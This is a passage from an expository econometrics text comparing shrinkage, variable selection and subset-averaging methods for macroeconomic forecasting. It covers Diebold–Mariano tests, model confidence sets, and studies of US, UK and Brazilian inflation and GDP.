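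Adding one predictor to a least-squares regression reduces squared bias by 0.0041 but increases estimation error by 0.0050. Every subset chosen in advance therefore forecasts worse than the mean, which has an excess error of 0.41. Using the data to choose the subset increases the error further. A 5% significance test keeps about 15 predictors, and those that pass with the right sign have estimates averaging 2.7 times their true value. The resulting forecast has an excess error of 0.55.

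Ridge regression does much better by multiplying every least-squares coefficient by 0.45. The shrinkage adds $0.55^2\times0.41=0.12$ in squared bias and reduces the estimation error to $0.45^2\times0.50=0.10$, for a total of 0.22. It works because both factors are squared, so using 45% of each coefficient keeps only 20% of the estimation error and leaves only 30% of the signal's variance as squared bias.

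The LASSO falls in between, at 0.32, but at its best penalty it keeps about 55 of the predictors. So its gain over the mean comes mostly from shrinkage, and a LASSO limited to five or ten predictors would lose nearly all of that gain. With still weaker signals, even the best penalty fails, as Shen and Xiu's theorem implies.

### How to tell which case applies

The correlations among the predictors are the easiest thing to check. If a few principal components explain much of the predictors' variance, some predictors can stand in for the factors. The target must also depend on those factors, and regressing it on each predictor separately can show whether it does. In the stand-in example, every series has a correlation of 0.5 with the target. With 200 observations, the typical t-statistic is about 8, so nearly all the series look significant.

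If the predictors are roughly uncorrelated, the t-statistics from a regression on all of them can help distinguish a case with a few strong predictors from one with many weak ones. With 100 worthless predictors, the squared t-statistics sum to about 100, give or take 14. In the case of many weak predictors, they sum to about 182, but on average only 0.5 predictors have a t-statistic beyond 3.5, a threshold chosen to make chance findings unlikely across 100 tests. If five predictors with coefficients of 0.29 produced the same sum, three or four of them would pass that threshold.

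Another useful check is to refit the model without the selected predictors. If the forecasts hardly get worse, the selected series were replaceable. If they get much worse, the selected predictors contain information that the rest lack. Bratsberg and colleagues found that non-overlapping sets of predictors forecast about equally well in factor models, and illustrated the same point with gene data from breast cancer patients. Unstable selection alone is less informative, because it occurs both when predictors are stand-ins for others and when they are weak.

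Formal tests can detect a sparse component on top of the factors. The one that Beyhum and Striaukas (2023) propose in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models* works as follows:

1. Estimate the factors and remove their influence from the target and from every predictor.
2. Find the largest absolute covariance between what is left of the target and what is left of any predictor.
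3. Use the LASSO on these remainders to estimate the noise, and simulate how large that covariance would be by chance.
4. Reject the pure factor model if the actual covariance is larger.

Beyhum and Striaukas often rejected the pure factor model in macroeconomic and financial data. Their test has little power against many small coefficients, so a rejection suggests that a few coefficients are sizeable, and a failure to reject does not rule out many small ones beyond the factors.

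In *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, Fan, Lou and Yu (2022) tested whether either model is adequate on its own. Using FRED-MD, they studied housing starts in the Northeast and the five-year Treasury yield, each over 1992–2007 and 2010–2020. They rejected the adequacy of factors alone in all four cases and of sparse regression alone in three. A model with both had an out-of-sample R² of 0.63 to 0.71, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the sparse model and 0.12 to 0.43 for factors.

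These predictions appear to use other series from the same month, which makes the sparse part easy to find. Other Treasury yields nearly determine the five-year yield, and building permits in the Northeast are a strong predictor of housing starts there. A forecaster looking a year ahead has no predictors so closely tied to the target, and should run the tests on the target at the horizon being forecast.

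Whether a factor model is adequate may also change over time. *Adaptive adequacy testing of high-dimensional factor-augmented regression model* (2025) applied four tests to FRED-MD series over the same two periods. In the first period, all four tests rejected the factor model for the number of people unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks and for unfilled orders for durable goods. In the second, they all rejected it for real consumption and for employment in trade, transport and utilities.

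## What forecast comparisons show

To choose between selection, shrinkage and subset averaging, economists have many times run them on the same data and compared their forecast errors. The most accurate method varies with the country, the variable being forecast, the horizon and the decade. Part of that variation is due to chance, so it helps to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

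### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each forecast date, take the difference between the squared errors of the two methods:

$$d_t=e_{1,t}^2-e_{2,t}^2.$$

If the methods are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. The test divides its sample average by the standard error of that average:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}},$$

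where $n$ is the number of forecasts. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, $\hat\omega^2$ is the variance of $d_t$ plus twice its covariances with its own values up to $h-1$ periods earlier. A statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test needs a lot of data. Suppose two methods have normally distributed errors with variances of 1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9. Then $d_t$ has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.84. A typical statistic reaches 1.96 only after about 270 independent forecasts, or more than 22 years of monthly data. With 48 forecasts, it is about 0.8.

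Overlapping forecast periods make $\bar d$ much less precise. If inflation over the next year is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks, the variance of $\bar d$ is about eight times what it would be without overlap. Three hundred monthly forecasts of yearly inflation then give about as much precision as 37 independent ones.

If one model only adds useless predictors to the other and the estimation window keeps growing, the two forecasts converge and the statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White showed in 2006 that estimating on windows of fixed length avoids this, because estimation error never disappears. The test then compares how well the methods forecast with that much data, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

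### The model confidence set

When many methods are tested in pairs, some can look better by chance. Suppose twenty methods are exactly as accurate as a benchmark, and a researcher runs a two-sided test on each at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one method looked significantly better would be about 40%.

Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason designed the model confidence set for this situation in 2011. One common version works as follows:

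1. For each method, compute how far its average loss exceeds the average over all methods, and divide by the standard error.
2. Take the largest of these statistics, which belongs to the worst method, and use resampled data to find how large it would be if all methods were equally accurate.
3. If chance can't explain it, drop that method and repeat.
4. Stop when chance can explain the remaining differences. The methods that are left form the set.

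In long samples, a 90% set contains the best method with at least 90% probability. If the set still contains most of the methods, the data can't separate them, but they aren't necessarily equally good.

### US inflation

In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2019, published in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2021), Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared 21 methods of forecasting US consumer price inflation. They took 122 series from FRED-MD, added four factors, and included lags of everything, which gave 508 predictors. The forecasts covered the 312 months from 1990 to 2015 at fifteen horizons: each of the next twelve months, and total inflation over the next three, six and twelve months.

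The LASSO forecasts use a penalty chosen by BIC. The complete subset regression (CSR) forecasts average all regressions on $k=4$ of the 20 predictors with the largest t-statistics. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a random walk.

| Method | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Total over 12 months | Average, 15 horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
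| Factors | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| CSR | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Bagging | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LASSO | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

For single months, the random walk is a weak benchmark. It predicts that inflation in a future month will equal inflation this month. If inflation were unrelated from one month to another, this forecast would have twice the mean squared error of always predicting the true mean, because it adds this month's noise to the future month's. The root mean squared error of predicting the mean would then be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, times that of the random walk. US inflation came close to this case beyond one month. Its correlation was 0.42 at a lag of one month,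 but averaged only about 0.01 over lags of 2 to 36 months. Much of the apparent gain at longer single-month horizons therefore comes from the choice of benchmark.

The autoregression is a harder benchmark to beat. The LASSO has an out-of-sample R² of about 0.15 relative to it one month ahead, and CSR has about 0.11, the same as Boot and Nibbering found for random subsets. Six months ahead, ridge regression still has an R² of 0.10, while CSR's is zero.

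Ridge regression ranks first among the linear methods in the table, but its average lead over the LASSO is only 0.02. Medeiros and colleagues say the shrinkage methods are hard to rank. They also suggest that the success of ridge regression and the random forest, neither of which limits the forecast to a few predictors, may support the case against sparsity. Ridge regression's small lead over the LASSO is weak evidence for that case.

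The methods differ much more for total inflation over a year. One likely reason is bias, which accumulates over the months while noise partly cancels. Suppose every monthly forecast is 0.1 percentage points too high. That is small compared with the standard deviation of monthly inflation, which was 0.27. Over twelve months, however, the bias adds up to 1.2 points, as much as the standard deviation of yearly inflation. The estimation samples included the high inflation of the 1970s, so any method that pulled its forecasts towards the historical mean would have forecast too high.

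The ranking of the LASSO and CSR also reversed between the two halves of the test. The p-values in the next table come from a confidence set computed for all horizons together. A value of 0.00 means even a 99% set would exclude the method.

| Method | Average ratio, 1990–2000 | p-value | Average ratio, 2001–2015 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CSR | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
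| LASSO | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In 2000, an economist could have used a test of forecast accuracy to reject the LASSO in favour of CSR with high confidence, but CSR would have been the wrong choice for the next fifteen years. The test accounts for chance within the period it covers, but not for later changes in the economy.

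Medeiros and colleagues used 50% confidence sets, which exclude methods more readily than the usual 90% sets do. Over the full period, the sets for most single horizons still included between 13 and 19 of the 21 methods. The set shrank to five methods only for total inflation over a year.

### Why the random forest won

A random forest averages many regression trees. For each horizon, Medeiros and colleagues built it like this:

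1. Resample the data in blocks, so that neighbouring months stay together.
2. Draw a random third of the predictors, and find the one predictor and threshold that best divide the months into a group with higher subsequent inflation and a group with lower.
3. Divide each group again in the same way, with a new random third of the predictors each time, until the groups contain about five observations.
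4. Find the group that today's predictors fall into, and forecast its average inflation.
5. Repeat this 500 times and average the forecasts.

Like CSR, the random forest averages many models built from random choices of predictors. But its trees can represent thresholds and interactions, such as an effect of unemployment that appears only when interest rates are low.

Two hybrids help to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of variable selection. One used the predictors the trees had chosen, but in linear regressions. The other ran a forest on only those predictors that the adaptive LASSO had kept. For total inflation over a year, the ratios were:

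| | Linear model | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors chosen by the adaptive LASSO | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Predictors chosen by the trees | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Switching from a linear model to a forest cut the ratio by about 0.16, while changing the predictors cut it by 0.02 or 0.03. Nonlinearity therefore explains most of the forest's advantage at this horizon. Nonlinearity brought no advantage one month ahead, where the linear model with the trees' predictors did best, with a ratio of 0.81. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues likewise found that nonlinear methods helped most at long horizons.

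The bias described above may also have affected the forest less. Its forecast is an average of past outcomes in similar months, so when inflation is low it can rely mainly on earlier months of low inflation. This would help explain why other nonlinear methods had mixed results. For total inflation over a year, boosted trees, which add small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, scored 0.71. A neural network with three hidden layers scored 0.90, and a LASSO on squares and products of the predictors scored 1.04.

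The evidence that the random forest forecasts better than ridge regression is weaker than the evidence that it beats the benchmarks. Outside recessions, it was significantly more accurate than ridge regression for total inflation over a year, but not for monthly inflation one, three or twelve months ahead. Its advantage over most rivals was larger in recessions, but only 34 of the 312 months were in recession.

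### The same contest with real-time data

The results above all use the January 2016 edition of FRED-MD. Medeiros and colleagues also ran some of the methods on the editions available at each forecast date from 2001 to 2015. The table compares the ratios for that period.

| Method | Month 1, revised | Month 1, real-time | Month 5, revised | Month 5, real-time | 12-month total, revised | 12-month total, real-time |
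|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Ridge regression | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In real time, the random forest clearly beat the benchmarks, but the adaptive LASSO did worse than the autoregression at 14 of the 15 horizons. The study's conclusion that machine learning methods clearly beat the benchmarks therefore doesn't hold for the adaptive LASSO. Its error ratio of 1.56 at five months probably reflects a few very large errors, since the ratio for absolute errors was 1.14.

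A sparse model puts large coefficients on a few series, so an odd value or a change of definition in one of them can make the forecast much worse. Ridge regression spreads that risk across many series. This may explain why the adaptive LASSO's forecasts worsened so much more with real-time data, but one experiment isn't enough to establish it. The real-time test didn't include CSR or the plain LASSO.

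### UK inflation from 2020 to 2023

The inflation surge that followed the pandemic was a much harder test. Pesaran and Smith forecast annual UK inflation for the 13 quarters from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023, by which time it had reached 10.2%. They estimated the models on expanding samples that began in 1979. The candidate predictors were 26 series and their changes, 52 in all.

Some models always included the latest level and change of UK inflation. Others also included the level and change of foreign inflation, averaged over the UK's trading partners and weighted by trade. The LASSO or OCMT then chose from the remaining candidates. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

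| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation only | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
| UK and foreign inflation | 0.79 | 1.38 | 2.99 |
| LASSO on all 52 candidates | 0.97 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| UK inflation, plus LASSO | 0.96 | 2.87 | 4.34 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus LASSO | 0.88 | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| UK inflation, plus OCMT | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus OCMT | 0.79 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
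| Bank of England | 1.33 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

Pesaran and Smith propose combining sparse selection with dense factors. But in their application, they use the estimated factor only to select predictors with OCMT, not in the forecasting regression. They didn't run OCMT without the factor, so the results don't show whether it improved the forecasts.

The results are more informative about foreign inflation, which serves as an observed global factor. Adding it as a predictor alongside UK inflation cut the forecast error by 14% one and two quarters ahead. The inflation surge was global, so foreign inflation was likely to be especially useful in this period.

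Using OCMT to add to these four predictors did not improve the forecasts. One quarter ahead, OCMT never selected another predictor, so its forecasts were identical to those made without selection. Two quarters ahead, it always added money growth, and the forecast error rose slightly.

The LASSO forecast poorly when it had to keep the preselected predictors. Two quarters ahead, cross-validation lowered its average penalty from 0.26 to 0.09, the model with UK and foreign inflation grew from 6 predictors to 16, and its error doubled. The plain LASSO had selected a measure of the output gap, so when UK output collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, it wrongly predicted a sharp fall in inflation.

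The best result four quarters ahead, OCMT's 2.46, depends heavily on a single forecast. In mid-2021 OCMT briefly selected twelve extra variables and correctly predicted very high inflation for the second quarter of 2022. Its total squared error over all 13 quarters was 37 lower than that of the model with UK and foreign inflation and no selection, and avoiding one error of 6.1 points would account for the whole difference. Pesaran and Smith decided against a Diebold–Mariano test because 13 correlated errors are too few.

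A good explanation of inflation may not help to forecast it. In the regressions, the change in oil prices during the quarter being forecast was highly significant, with a t-statistic of 3.9. The previous quarter's change, which a forecaster would know, had a t-statistic of only 1.4.

### Brazilian inflation and GDP

Garcia and colleagues found that screened CSR forecast Brazilian inflation best at most horizons. Santos and Nolau (2022), in *Previsão de Inflação*, a paper from Brazil's Institute for Applied Economic Research, made a similar comparison on later data. They used 224 predictors, including experts' forecasts, and estimated each model on rolling windows of about thirteen and a half years. The models' forecasts covered the four years to late 2019. CSR again used $k=4$ and the 20 predictors with the largest t-statistics.

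The table gives root mean squared errors relative to an autoregression, calculated from their results. For horizons beyond one month, the forecasts are of totals over the period.

| Method | Inflation, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | GDP, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
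| Ridge regression | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CSR | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Factors | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Experts' average | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.86 | – | – | – | – |

The random forest, which had been the most accurate method in the US comparison, did worse than the autoregression throughout. The shorter samples are a likely reason, since each split in a tree leaves fewer observations to average. CSR did well for GDP over six months but was no longer the most accurate for inflation, as it had been in the earlier study. Over a year, the autoregression forecast inflation better than all the more elaborate methods, and the experts were more accurate than the autoregression.

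The experts' success is more impressive because the models had an unfair advantage. The paper's introduction describes the data as real-time, but its results section says that the models used some figures before they were published, when the experts could not have seen them.

Another problem with the paper's headline result for inflation over three months is that Santos and Nolau chose the best machine learning method for the combination at each horizon using errors from the test itself. The combination's error was 0.606, compared with 0.612 for the adaptive LASSO, and this hindsight could easily produce so small a gain. Even without the hindsight, the twelve-month results would rest on very little evidence, because 48 months contain only four separate years.

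### Results by target and horizon

The table collects comparisons from this and earlier sections. A method's lead counts if a formal test supports it or if it holds across many targets.

| Target and horizon | Study | Most accurate | Main rival | Does the lead count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, most single months up to a year ahead | Medeiros and colleagues | Random forest | Ridge regression | No |
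| US inflation, total over a year | Medeiros and colleagues | Boosted trees | Random forest | No |
| 130 US series, one month | Boot and Nibbering | Random subsets | Ridge regression | Yes, but it is under one point of R² |
| US industrial production, one month | Boot and Nibbering | Random subsets | LASSO | No |
| US industrial production, one year | De Mol and colleagues | Factors | Ridge regression | No |
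| US equity premium, one quarter | Elliott and colleagues | CSR | Ridge regression | No |
| UK inflation, one and two quarters | Pesaran and Smith | UK and foreign inflation, no selection | The same, plus OCMT | No |
| UK inflation, four quarters | Pesaran and Smith | UK inflation, plus OCMT | UK and foreign inflation, no selection | No |
| Brazilian inflation, total over a year, 2012–15 | Garcia and colleagues | Screened CSR | Adaptive LASSO | No |
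| Brazilian inflation, one month, 2015–19 | Santos and Nolau | LASSO | Screened CSR | No |
| Brazilian inflation, total over a year, 2015–19 | Santos and Nolau | Experts | Autoregression | No |
| Brazilian GDP, total over six months | Santos and Nolau | Screened CSR | Ridge regression | No |
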